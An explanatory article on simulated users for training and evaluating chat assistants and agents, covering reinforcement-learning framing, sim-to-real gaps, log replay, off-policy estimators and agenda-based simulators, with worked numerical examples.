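# Simulated users for training and testing interactive AI systems

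## What a simulated user is and what it is used for

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a program that takes the place of a person interacting with a computer system. Developers of chat assistants, search engines, recommender systems and AI agents use simulated users to train or test their systems. The program may consist of hand-written rules, a statistical model fitted to recorded conversations, or a large language model instructed to behave like a customer. In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, Balog and Zhai (2024) define the problem as building an agent that, given a task, a system and some information about a user, can produce the actions this user might take to complete the task with that system. How closely those actions must match a real person's depends on the use, and much of the research concerns this question.

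### One simulated conversation

Suppose an airline is building a chat assistant that changes bookings. Before a conversation starts, the simulator receives a *user goal* to move a Madrid flight from Friday to Sunday for a fee of no more than €60. The assistant has no access to this goal. The simulated customer opens with "I need to change my flight." The assistant asks for the booking reference and the new date, and the customer supplies both. The assistant offers a Sunday morning flight with an €85 change fee, which the customer turns down as too expensive. The assistant then offers an evening flight with a €40 fee, the customer agrees, and the assistant makes the change and confirms it. The simulator ends the conversation, and a separate program compares the new booking with the goal.

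Each message is a *turn*, and the whole conversation is a *rollout*. The assistant's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose each reply. Engineers can write a policy by hand, or an algorithm can learn it. In an assistant built on a language model, the model is the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible reply.

A simulator also needs a stopping rule. Usually it can end the conversation itself, and a cap on length ends any conversation it lets run too long. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) sets the cap at five exchanges because 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats between people and AI models, are no longer than that.

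The last part is the *reward*, a number that measures how well the conversation went. For dialogues with a definite task, Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, suggest a large reward at the end for success and a small penalty for every turn. With 20 points for a correct booking and one point off for each reply, the airline's assistant earns 16 for booking correctly in four replies. If it had asked about the customer's budget in its first reply, it could have skipped the €85 offer and earned 17. A curt assistant that made the same booking in four replies would also earn 16, because this reward doesn't measure courtesy.

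### The user as the environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy to collect more reward. In a conversation, the user determines what follows the system's action, as the rules and the opponent do after a move in a board game. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the dialogue system as the agent and the user as the environment.

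Let *h* be the history, meaning everything both sides have written up to and including the user's latest turn. The policy π picks a reply *a* with probability π(*a* | *h*). The user then writes the next turn *u* with probability P(*u* | *h*, *a*). Appending *a* and *u* to *h* gives the next history. For a given history and reply, the user's behavior therefore determines the distribution over next histories, which is the role of the transition function in reinforcement learning.

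*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) writes the probability of a complete rollout as a product, with one factor for each user turn and one for each assistant reply. Replacing people with a simulator changes all the user factors and leaves the assistant's alone, so small differences in user behavior multiply over the conversation. If people object to a wrong answer 40% of the time and a simulator does so 10% of the time, three wrong answers in a row will draw three objections in 6.4% of cases with people, but in 0.1% with the simulator. An assistant trained on that simulator would get almost no practice with a customer who keeps objecting.

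What the training tries to maximize is the *expected return*:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after successive replies, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (the airline example used γ = 1). E is the average over all the rollouts that this policy and this user would produce together. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, point out that the formula usually leaves out the user, and they add the user's policy to it. The same assistant has different expected returns with patient and impatient users.

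Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, raise J by running many rollouts and adjusting the policy's parameters to make the replies in high-scoring rollouts more probable. They need only samples from P, not a formula for it, so anything that can produce user turns will work, whether a rulebook or a language model. They also have to explore by sometimes trying replies that currently look worse, since otherwise they would never find out that one of them works better.

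The system sees only part of the user's state. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) lists the user's goal, memory and preferences among the factors that shape a response but that no system can observe. The assistant has to infer them from the conversation history. Suppose 70% of the airline's customers want the cheapest change and 30% want the earliest flight, and that 90% of the first group would refuse the €85 offer, compared with 10% of the second. The chance of a refusal is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. After a refusal, the probability that the customer wants the cheapest change rises from 70% to 0.63/0.66, or about 95%. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, and the running estimate of what the user wants is called the belief state. If a simulated user states its whole goal in the opening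 turn, the assistant doesn't have to infer it and has no reason to learn to ask.

For agents that use tools, the environment includes both the user and the software that responds to the agent's actions, such as an airline's database. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats user replies, webpages, terminal outputs and responses from other software as things that a learned model of an environment can predict. Predicted user replies are harder to check than predicted database responses. A developer can compare a predicted database response with what the database returns, but a customer quoted €85 might refuse, haggle, accept or ask about refunds, and a good simulator has to produce each of these reactions about as often as people do.

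### Three jobs for a simulator

Simulated users generate user turns for training a system or testing a finished one, and they rate how an interaction went. Developers often use something else for the rating. For example, τ-bench is a benchmark in which simulated customers make requests of a customer-service agent. It determines whether the agent succeeded by automatically checking the final database and the information the agent gave, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes. Suh and colleagues had two language models judge each conversation on a scale from 0 to 10 and used the average score as the reward. The judges, unlike the assistant, could see the hidden goal.

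A simulator can do one of these jobs well and another badly, because each has different requirements. J is the expected return with people, and Ĵ is the expected return with simulated users. A test needs Ĵ to be close to J for the systems being tested. If the only question is which of two systems is better, Ĵ just has to rank them in the same order as J. In an example from Bernard and Balog, two systems succeed with real users 10% and 20% of the time. One simulator gives rates of 5% and 80%, and another gives 15% and 25%. Both rank the systems correctly, but only the second gives a usable idea of how good they are.

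Training requires more of the simulator. Suppose Ĵ is never off by more than ε for any policy that training might reach. The policy that scores highest with the simulator then scores at most 2ε below the best policy with real people, because the simulator may have overrated the first by ε and underrated the second by ε. Accuracy across all these policies is a demanding condition because most of them do not exist yet when developers check the simulator, and they may lead conversations into situations that no recorded user encountered.

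Bernard and Balog want a simulator used for training to behave as much like real users as possible, and one used for testing to predict a success rate close to the real one. To test whether these aims coincide, they took five collections of recorded conversations, on subjects from bus timetables to shopping, and built five simulators that differed in patience and in attitude towards success. For each collection, they ranked four of the simulators by resemblance to real users and by error in the predicted success rate. On one collection, a simulator that beat another on both measures of resemblance missed the real success rate by about 80 percentage points, while the other missed it by 20. Six of the ten correlations between the two kinds of ranking were negative.

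The numbers themselves are weak evidence. The experiment used a formula to classify conversations as successful, with weights that Bernard and Balog call somewhat arbitrary, and each ranking had only four entries. It shows that the rankings can diverge, but not how often they do so with real outcomes. They can diverge because a success rate is an average, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out, whereas a policy in training responds to each turn.

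A simulated user's ratings can be a separate source of error from its behavior in conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent throughout. The simulators behaved more uniformly and cooperatively than the people, giving more information at the start and pushing back less when things went wrong. Many of them also rated the agent more generously. When one model both plays the user and rates the assistant, the assistant may therefore get an easier conversation and a more generous rating than it would from a person.

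### Why simulate, and what can go wrong

The most obvious reason to simulate users is to save money. Trial-and-error learning requires a great many conversations, and paying people to hold them is expensive. Gao and colleagues wrote that conversations with the simulators of 2018 cost virtually nothing. Language-model users require computing time, but a developer can run them overnight, in parallel, without recruiting anyone.

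Repeatability matters more for testing. People do a task differently once they have done it before, so, as Balog and Zhai note, every new round of a user study needs new participants. A live comparison on a company's real traffic cannot be rerun later for a system that did not exist at the time. A simulated user can restart from the same goal and settings any number of times. Researchers can also change one of its traits, such as patience, while holding the others constant, which is hard to do with people.

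Simulation also avoids exposing people to untested systems. Tennenholtz and colleagues stress the safety and reputational risks of live experiments with unvalidated policies. The concern is greatest early in training, when the system explores by deliberately trying different replies, some of which will be bad.

None of this requires a perfect simulator. Balog and Zhai compare simulation to search-engine research, where the standard test collections tend to rank search systems reliably even though their judgments of which documents are relevant are incomplete. This is a fair defense of using simulation to compare systems, but it applies less well to training, because an algorithm that searches for the highest Ĵ will tend to favor policies that the simulator overrates.

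Researchers in information retrieval were already simulating search queries in the 1970s, but the work that led to today's assistants began with spoken-dialogue systems. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed statistical user models for evaluating such systems in 1997. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) treated dialogue design as an optimization problem and modeled the conversation as a Markov decision process. By 2006 the established method, as Schatzmann and colleagues described it, was to fit a user model to recorded dialogues and then let the dialogue system learn by interacting with it. Agenda-based simulators, which keep the user's pending requests in a stack, followed in 2007. Once general language models could hold a conversation, most researchers prompted one to play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) instead presents models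 trained specifically to write the user's side, and by 2026 developers were using both kinds, in training as well as in benchmarks.

Simulators have become more fluent, but the central difficulty is still the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how a system performs with simulated users and how it performs with people. Suh and colleagues measured this gap by training copies of one small assistant against different simulators, keeping everything else the same, and having 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing language model earned increasing rewards from its simulated partner, but with people it won only 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained original, which is indistinguishable from chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%. Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the transition function. A role-playing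 model reacts in nearly the same way each time, while people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and lose their temper, so the assistant had trained on only a narrow range of the conversations it would later have.

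## Deciding between logged conversations and a simulated user

A company that wants to replace a chat assistant often has thousands of recorded conversations between the old version and its customers. The people in these logs are real, so the first question is whether the logs can show how the new version would do. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2021) gives two practical alternatives to testing on live users. One is *off-policy evaluation*, which uses interactions logged under an old policy to estimate how a new one would do, and the other is a user simulator.

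A developer who only wants to grade single replies may not need a simulated user. The new assistant can read a recorded history and write the next reply, which a person or a judge model then scores. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) classifies this as static evaluation because the reply has no influence on later turns. The score therefore leaves out the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. If an airline's assistant asks about the customer's budget, for example, the benefit comes only after the customer answers.

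### Replaying recorded users

Sending a new assistant the recorded user turns one at a time fails as a test of whole conversations as soon as the assistant does something different from the original, because the user's replies stay the same. Suppose the recorded customer turned down an €85 change fee as too expensive. If the new assistant starts with the €40 flight, the replayed customer still complains about the price.

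In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, with one agent told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. One simulator they tested could choose when to send each recorded message, but could not change the messages or their order. In 96.1% of its replays, it responded passively at least once, accepting whatever the agent had done or telling it to continue. Their own simulator instead extracts from the recording what the user wanted, how the user judged the work, and what prompted each request. With this simulator, the agent that avoided the unwanted actions won 66.3% of comparisons. With the simulator limited to recorded messages, it won 55.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Nobody knows what the original users would have said to either agent, so the test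 shows that the new simulator reacts to differences between agents, but not that each reaction is right.

Replay can also rank a worse system above a better one. MultiWOZ is a collection of conversations in which one person played a customer looking for services such as hotels and restaurants, and another played the assistant. Its standard success score combines the recorded customer turns with a new system's replies and checks whether the replies contain the requested information. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) compared this score with the results of 400 conversations per system with paid users. A system called LAVA, which had been trained to maximize the replay score, reached 94.8% on it, more than the human assistants in the recordings (82.3%), but succeeded in only 63% of its conversations with people. Another system,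 AuGPT, scored only 67% on replay but succeeded with people 91% of the time. Across the four systems tested, the correlation between replay score and success with people was −0.46.

Replay can also underestimate a model's performance. In *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022), one model scored 85.4% on replayed turns and 91.0% with a simulator that responded to it. A developer therefore can't correct replay scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Benchmarks with user messages written in advance have the same weakness, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes the resulting conversations as unnatural and shallow. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the order of the user's aims fixed but uses a set of rules to choose each reaction, such as a correction or a missing detail, based on what the tested model has just written.

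### Reweighting the logs

Off-policy evaluation keeps the recorded conversations unchanged but adjusts how much each one counts. Conversations that are more likely under the new policy than the old one count for more, and the rest count for less.

Let π₀ be the old policy, π the new one, and τ a logged conversation with *T* assistant replies and total reward R(τ). Both policies talk to the same kind of people, so the user factors in the probability of τ are identical and cancel when we divide the probability under π by the probability under π₀. What remains is the *importance weight*:

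w(τ) = [π(a₁ | h₁) / π₀(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π(a_T | h_T) / π₀(a_T | h_T)]

The expected return of the new policy is the sum over all conversations of their probability under π times their reward. Replacing that probability with the probability under π₀ times w(τ) gives

J(π) = E₀[w(τ) R(τ)]

where E₀ is the average over conversations with the old policy. The *importance-sampling estimate* is the average of w(τ)R(τ) over the logs. It requires no model of the user at all, which is its great attraction.

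Suppose the old airline assistant asks about the budget in 50% of its conversations and the new one asks in 75%, with no other difference. A conversation with the question gets a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and one without it gets 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If conversations with the question earn 17 points and those without it earn 16, the estimate is 0.5 × 1.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = 16.75, which is what the new assistant would earn on average.

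The weights become more uneven as conversations get longer. They always average 1 under the old policy, so their spread depends on their *second moment*, the average of w². In this example it is 0.5 × 1.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 1.25. If the two policies differ this much at every turn, regardless of what came before, the second moments multiply, giving 1.25²⁰, or about 87, after 20 turns. A common rule of thumb divides the number of logged conversations by the second moment to get the *effective sample size*, which for 10,000 conversations of 20 turns is about 115. With 5 turns it would be about 3,300, and with 40 turns about one.

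The weights behind these numbers vary widely. A typical 20-turn conversation, in which the old assistant made each choice ten times, has a weight of 0.06. A conversation in which it always made the new assistant's preferred choice has a weight of about 3,300, but occurs only about once in a million conversations. Most samples of 10,000 contain none, and a sample that does contain one will give an inflated estimate.

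Two language models can differ far more than this, because each reply is a long series of word choices. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that pairs of agents assigned to the same recorded action sequences. The ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

### Reducing the variance

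The simplest remedy is *clipping*, which replaces every weight above a cap with the cap itself. In the 20-turn example, a cap of 50 reduces the second moment from 87 to about 15. It also makes the estimate too low, by about 16% if every conversation earned the same reward, because it lowers the weights of the conversations most typical of the new policy.

A *self-normalized* estimate divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights instead of the number of conversations. It always stays within the range of rewards in the logs. It has some bias in small samples, which disappears as the logs grow. When one weight is much larger than all the others, the estimate is close to the reward of that one conversation.

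A *per-turn* estimate multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that turn, since later replies can't have affected that reward. This helps if rewards arrive throughout the conversation. It helps little with the airline's assistant, which gets nearly all its reward for the booking at the end.

The *doubly robust* estimator adds a learned model. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it from single decisions to sequences. Let Q̂(h, a) be the model's prediction of the remaining reward after reply *a*, and let V̂(h) be the average of these predictions over the replies that the new policy might give. Starting from the last turn and working back, the estimate for a logged conversation is

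D_t = V̂(h_t) + ρ_t [r_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(h_t, a_t)]

where ρ_t is the probability ratio for turn *t* alone, and D is zero after the last turn. The model supplies a baseline, and the bracket corrects it by the difference between what happened and what the model predicted.

Suppose a model of the budget question predicts 16.8 points with the question and 16.1 without it. Its baseline for the new policy is 0.75 × 16.8 + 0.25 × 16.1 = 16.625. The logged conversations earned 17 with the question and 16 without it, so the average correction is 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.125. The total is again 16.75. The weights now multiply errors of 0.2 and 0.1 points instead of rewards of 17 and 16, so they distort the estimate much less.

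This estimate is unbiased however poor the model is, as long as the old policy's probabilities are known and the model is fitted and corrected on different logs. If the probabilities also have to be estimated, the bias disappears in large samples as long as either the estimated probabilities or the model is correct, which is why the estimate is called doubly robust.

A user simulator can provide the baseline. The developer starts it from a logged history, has the new assistant finish the conversation many times, and averages the rewards. Real data can then correct the simulator's errors. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies the same idea to ratings. Language models playing different kinds of raters provide the baseline, and human ratings correct it.

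Long conversations remain a problem even with a perfect baseline. Jiang and Li proved a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate when the state is the entire history, as in conversation, and the reward comes at the end. The limit is a sum over turns, in which each term is the unpredictability of what happens next multiplied by the square of the weight accumulated so far. Even someone who knows exactly how users behave on average can't be sure what a particular customer will say, and the weights magnify that uncertainty.

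Training can avoid the weights altogether. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that any positive number *u* is at least 1 + log *u*. When rewards are never negative, applying this inequality to the weights gives a lower bound on the new policy's expected return. Maximizing the bound amounts to fine-tuning a model on logged replies, with more emphasis on those from high-reward conversations. The bound is exact only when the new policy equals the old one, so it can guide an improvement but doesn't give a usable estimate for a very different policy. The logs in this paper were conversations with simulated users.

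### What the logs must contain

All the weighted estimates depend on *propensities*, the probabilities with which the old policy chose its replies. An assistant built on a language model can record them as it writes, but the record is valid only for that model version, prompt and sampling setting. Transcripts of human agents don't include propensities. Estimating them afterwards requires a model of the old policy, and that model's errors multiply over the conversation just as the weights do.

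The other condition is *overlap*. The old policy must have had some chance of giving every reply that the new one might give. If the old airline assistant never offered a refund, reweighting its logs can't show how customers respond to one. The problem is especially severe if the old assistant always gave the same reply to the same history, because its logs then contain no alternatives. One warning sign is an average weight well below 1, which suggests that the conversations most typical of the new policy are missing from the sample.

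### The simulator's bias

With a simulated user, the developer can test any policy, including one that behaves in ways the logged assistant never did, and can repeat the test until the random error is negligible. But repetition doesn't reduce the simulator's bias. Suppose the true success rate is 70% and a simulator gives 78%. The standard error is about half a percentage point with 10,000 simulated conversations and about a twentieth of a point with a million, but the estimate is still 8 points too high.

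As a rough rule, a simulator is the better choice when its bias is smaller than the standard error of the estimate from the logs. With 10,000 logged conversations of 20 turns, and the moderate policy difference used above, the standard error of a 70% success rate is about 4.3 points. With 5-turn conversations, it falls to 0.8 points, and few simulators are likely to have a smaller bias. The rule is hard to apply because the bias can't be calculated from the simulator, whereas the standard error can be calculated from the logs. Jiang and Li make this criticism of all estimates that rely on a fitted model of the environment.

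Fitting the simulator to the logs doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Tennenholtz and colleagues examined a common method in which an annotator reads each complete conversation and labels it, for example as "frustrated user". The simulator then learns to write user turns that match the label. But the label depends partly on what the old assistant did. If the old assistant's bad answers caused the frustration, a simulator given that label will write frustrated turns even when a new assistant answers perfectly.

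In one example, an assistant recommends two products equally often. Customers buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so half of the logged conversations end in a purchase. A new assistant that always recommends the first product would succeed 80% of the time with real customers. But a simulator that uses "purchase" as a label, and draws it as often as it occurs in the logs, would still produce a 50% purchase rate, so the test would miss the whole improvement.

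Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, for a conversation of T turns, the weights needed to correct such a simulator have a variance of at least (1 + η)^T − 1, where η is the least variance that any one turn contributes. For η = 0.25 and 20 turns, this is about 86, the same as in the importance-sampling example. Labels taken from the whole conversation therefore bring back the high variance that the simulator was supposed to avoid.

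Their experiment trained simulators on conversations with nine shopping assistants of different styles and tested them on four others. With a very terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per turn and the standard simulator wrote 25.4. Across the four test assistants, the variance in how much the simulated users wrote was 1.8 times the human variance in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in conversations of six or more turns. One remedy is to use only labels fixed before the conversation, such as a user's patience. Another is to update the user's state at every turn from the history so far, which reduced the ratio in the longest conversations to 1.4. Also giving the simulator the new assistant's instructions reduced it to 1.07. The amount of text is an indirect measure, and a simulator could match it and still make the wrong decisions.

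### Results from practice

Two older studies compared logs and simulators against human results and reached opposite conclusions. In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) introduced ENIGMA, which directly estimates how much more often each combination of history and reply occurs under the new policy than it appears in the logs. Because it doesn't multiply ratios turn by turn, it doesn't need the old policy's propensities. They trained 24 flight-booking agents, had 20 people hold 100 conversations with each, and estimated each agent's score from the other 23 agents' logs. On average, the estimates correlated with the human results at 0.96, compared with 0.73 for a simulated customer trained on the available data. Among the better agents, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.37.

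Lubis and colleagues trained a *critic*, a model that predicts the final reward from the conversation history and the next reply. The history is always real, which avoids the mismatches of replay. The critic's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with human success rates, compared with −0.46 for the replay score and 0.99 for a rule-based simulator.

Overlap between the logged agents and the one being tested probably explains much of the disagreement. The 24 booking agents differed only in their settings and in how much of the same data they had learned from, so the logs of 23 were a good guide to the last. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their test on 29 small-talk agents, the correlation was 0.97, but it fell to 0.65 once they removed the logs of similar agents. The critic learned from conversations between two people, which were unlike those of any of the systems. The simulators also differed,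 since one was learned and the other hand-written. Even the successful simulator was roughly right only about the order of the systems, since its success rates were 7 to 29 points below those with people. The correlation of 0.99 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from only four systems.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, show how a developer can create overlap by asking a narrower question. Seven students used a health coach built on a language model and rated 280 of its replies. Ozolcer and Bae evaluated only two of the coach's choices at each turn: which tool to use, if any, and whether to be concise or detailed. These choices have eight possible combinations, far fewer than the possible replies, so the weights stayed manageable, and a cap of 50 affected at most 0.29% of them. Ozolcer and Bae had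 to estimate the propensities. They also treated each turn as a separate decision, so their figures leave out any effect a tool has on the rest of the conversation, and they don't claim to measure long-term value.

Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.30, compared with 0.04 for never using one, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The result also depended on the weights given to different goals, because never using a tool did slightly better on both the unweighted objective score and estimated satisfaction. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool was worse on both measures. Seven people in four groups are too few to establish this difference, but it is a good reason to check the results for each group as well as the average. Ozolcer and Bae used a small simulator to test a policy that explores the user's preferences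 in the first two turns, and goal success in the simulator rose from 93.5% to 97%.

Liu and colleagues used logs to build a simulator of an agent's whole environment. Their model takes the history and the agent's latest action and predicts a compressed version of what the agent will see next. The agent acts on that prediction, and this repeats until the model predicts the end of the task. They tested the simulator on question answering, online shopping and two text-based worlds, using agents weakened by mixing in random actions. Over six comparisons, its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with real performance. The correlation was 0.48 for the self-normalized estimate, −0.15 for the doubly robust one and −0.61 for plain importance sampling, even though all three were given the old agent's propensities.

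That is strong evidence against using plain importance sampling for long agent tasks, but weaker evidence for the new method. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of one agent, from normal to completely random, and the correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted scores were close to the real ones. The environments were webpages and text worlds, with no people in them. The method also steers each prediction towards situations where the agent's later actions are likely. A customer's reply can't depend on what the assistant will say afterwards, so this steering could introduce the same look-ahead error as labels taken from complete conversations when the method is applied to users.

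The table sets out the choice for a developer with around 10,000 logged conversations.

| | Logs are the better choice | A simulated user is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | One decision or a few turns, with an effective sample size in the thousands | Twenty turns or more, with an effective sample size near 100 or below |
| Overlap | The new policy changes how often the assistant gives replies that it already gave | The new policy asks new questions, uses new tools or comes from a different model |
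| Logging quality | Each turn has its propensity, and each conversation has a reliable outcome | Only transcripts exist, or the old assistant always gave the same reply |
| Cost of a wrong answer | High, if the lower end of the confidence interval is still better than the old policy | Low, as when choosing which drafts to develop; if high, confirm the result in a small trial with people |

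## Rule-based and statistical simulators, and the dialogue policies trained on them

Before language models, most simulated users produced *dialogue acts*, a coded form of what a person means, instead of sentences. "I'd like Thai food" becomes inform(food=Thai), and "What's the phone number?" becomes request(phone). Food and phone are *slots*, and Thai is a value of the food slot. Dialogue acts suited the spoken-dialogue systems of the time, in which a speech recognizer and a parser turned the caller's words into acts, a dialogue manager chose an act in reply, and other components turned that act into speech. Only the dialogue manager had a policy to learn, so a simulator could exchange acts with it and ignore the many ways people phrase a request.

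### From pairs of acts to a user with a goal

In 1997, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical user model that consists of a table of probabilities, P(user act | last system act). It is called a *bigram* model because it uses pairs of consecutive acts. A researcher fills in the table by counting how often each user act follows each system act in recorded dialogues. If callers answered 80 out of 100 questions about their destination with a city, the simulator answers that question with a city 80% of the time.

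In their 2006 survey, Schatzmann and colleagues show how such a simulated user contradicts itself. It answers New York when the system asks where it is flying from, and New York again when the system asks where it is flying to. Both replies are common, but the simulator chooses the second independently of the first. If 20% of callers fly from New York and 20% fly to it, the simulator requests this impossible flight in 4% of dialogues. It may also change its destination halfway through or keep repeating itself, so its dialogues often run long.

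Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that if a simulated user has no goal, nobody can determine whether the system succeeded. This is also a problem for training, because the system can't be rewarded for success.

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert later restricted the table to sensible pairs of system and user actions. For example, when the system asks for one slot, the user either fills that slot or offers a value for another one. The two probabilities describe how cooperative the user is and how much initiative it takes, but the user can still contradict itself. Scheffler and Young gave the user a fixed goal and drew a network of every path a dialogue could take. At some points in the network the user chooses at random, such as whether to mumble, and at others the goal determines the choice.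 This made the user consistent, but they had to map all the paths in advance. Pietquin removed the need for this network by making Levin's probabilities depend on the goal and on a record of what the user had already said, but had to set their values by hand.

### The agenda-based simulator

In 2007, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, found a compact way to keep a user consistent without any training data. The user's goal consists of *constraints*, which describe the place the user is looking for, and *requests*, which are the facts the user wants to learn about it. At the start, the simulator turns each constraint into an inform act and each request into a request act, and puts them on a stack with bye() at the bottom. This stack is the *agenda*. Each turn then has four steps:

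1. The simulator updates the goal. It fills in any requested facts that the system has just given. If the system asks about a slot that the goal doesn't mention, the simulator can add a constraint.
2. Each item in the system's act pushes one act onto the stack. A wrong value triggers a correction and a question triggers an answer. An item that needs no reaction triggers an empty act.
3. The simulator deletes empty acts, duplicates and requests that the system has already answered.
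4. The simulator pops *n* acts off the top of the stack, and these form the user's reply. It draws *n* at random, usually a small number. A user with a higher *n* volunteers more.

Suppose a user wants a Thai restaurant in the center and needs its name and phone number.

| Turn | System's act | Pushed | Popped as the reply | Left on the stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | inform(food=Thai), inform(area=center), request(name), request(phone), bye() |
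| 1 | hello() | nothing | inform(food=Thai) | inform(area=center), request(name), request(phone), bye() |
| 2 | confirm(food=Turkish), request(price) | inform(price=cheap), negate(food=Thai) | negate(food=Thai) | inform(price=cheap), inform(area=center), request(name), request(phone), bye() |
| 3 | confirm(food=Thai) | affirm() | affirm(), inform(price=cheap), inform(area=center) | request(name), request(phone), bye() |
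| 4 | inform(name=Lotus, food=Thai, price=cheap, area=center) | nothing | request(phone) | bye() |
| 5 | inform(phone=555 0142) | nothing | bye() | empty |

In turn 2 the system has misheard "Thai" as "Turkish". The correction has priority, so the answer about price stays underneath it until turn 3, when the user says something like "Yes, somewhere cheap in the center." In turn 4 the offer already includes a name, so the simulator deletes request(name).

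The stack also helps at the start of training, when the system's acts are random. Schatzmann and Young (2009) note in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* that the simulated user can then take the initiative and pursue its goal. A bigram user can only react to the system's last act.

An *error channel* is a program that simulates mishearing by corrupting some of the user's acts before they reach the system. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) describes a movie-booking simulator that can change the type of act, drop a slot, change a slot's value, or replace both the slot and its value. If each user turn has a 25% chance of an error, only 32% of dialogues with four user turns are free of errors (0.75⁴). Training without such errors gives a policy little incentive to learn to confirm what the user said.

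In the 2007 simulator, people set all the probabilities by hand. Schatzmann and Young estimated the probabilities of the pushes from 160 recorded dialogues. The recordings contain what the callers said but not the stacks behind it, so the stacks have to be inferred. The algorithm, a form of *expectation-maximization*, starts with a guess at the probabilities and lists every sequence of stacks that could have produced the caller's acts. It weights each sequence by its probability under the current guess, counts how often each kind of push occurs in the weighted list, and uses the counts to make the next guess. To limit the number of probabilities, Schatzmann and Young grouped system acts into about 30 situations and pushes into about 30 types.

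### Learning a policy against the simulator

The policy needs a description of the dialogue so far that is small enough to learn from. This description often records only whether each slot is unknown, known or confirmed. With four slots, that gives 3⁴ = 81 states, regardless of how many cities or restaurants there are. Schatzmann and Young also tracked the number of matching venues and the recognizer's confidence, among other things, which gave 57,600 states. Their policy chose among nine broad actions, such as asking for a slot, confirming one, or making an offer, and a fixed rule filled in the details.

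*Q-learning* is one of the simplest ways to find a good policy. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward still to come if the system takes action *a* in state *s*. After each turn, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here *r* is the reward for the turn, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the estimate for asking about price is 10, the reward for the turn is −1, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 14. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 13 = 10.3. Early in training the system mostly tries random actions, and later it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

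The 2007 system used a belief state instead of a single state, so its policy could learn how likely it had to be that the caller had said "Turkish" before the system made an offer.

Schatzmann and colleagues used the same reward as in the airline example, 20 points for success and one point off per turn. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of its dialogues, taking 8 turns each time, and its failures run to a limit of 25 turns. Its expected return is

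0.8 × (20 − 8) − 0.2 × 25 = 0.8 × 12 − 5 = 4.6

Adding a confirmation question would lengthen the successful dialogues to 9 turns. If *p* is the new success rate, the return becomes 11p − 25(1 − p), which exceeds 4.6 only if *p* is above 82.2%, so the question is worth asking only if it raises the success rate by about 2.2 points or more. Schatzmann and Young gave 100 points for success instead of 20, which would reduce the required improvement to 0.7 points. A larger success reward therefore favours a more cautious policy, yet Schatzmann and colleagues called their choice of 20 for success and −1 per turn "arbitrary".

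### The first trials with people

The 2007 policy started from random behavior and was trained on 60,000 simulated dialogues. Its average reward levelled off at about 14 points after roughly 25,000 dialogues. Forty people then used it to find bars, hotels and restaurants in a fictitious town. It recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues (90.6%), even though the recognizer got about 30% of the words wrong. The trial showed that a policy trained on a hand-written simulated user could work for people. Because it tested no other policy, it didn't show that training on another simulator would have been worse.

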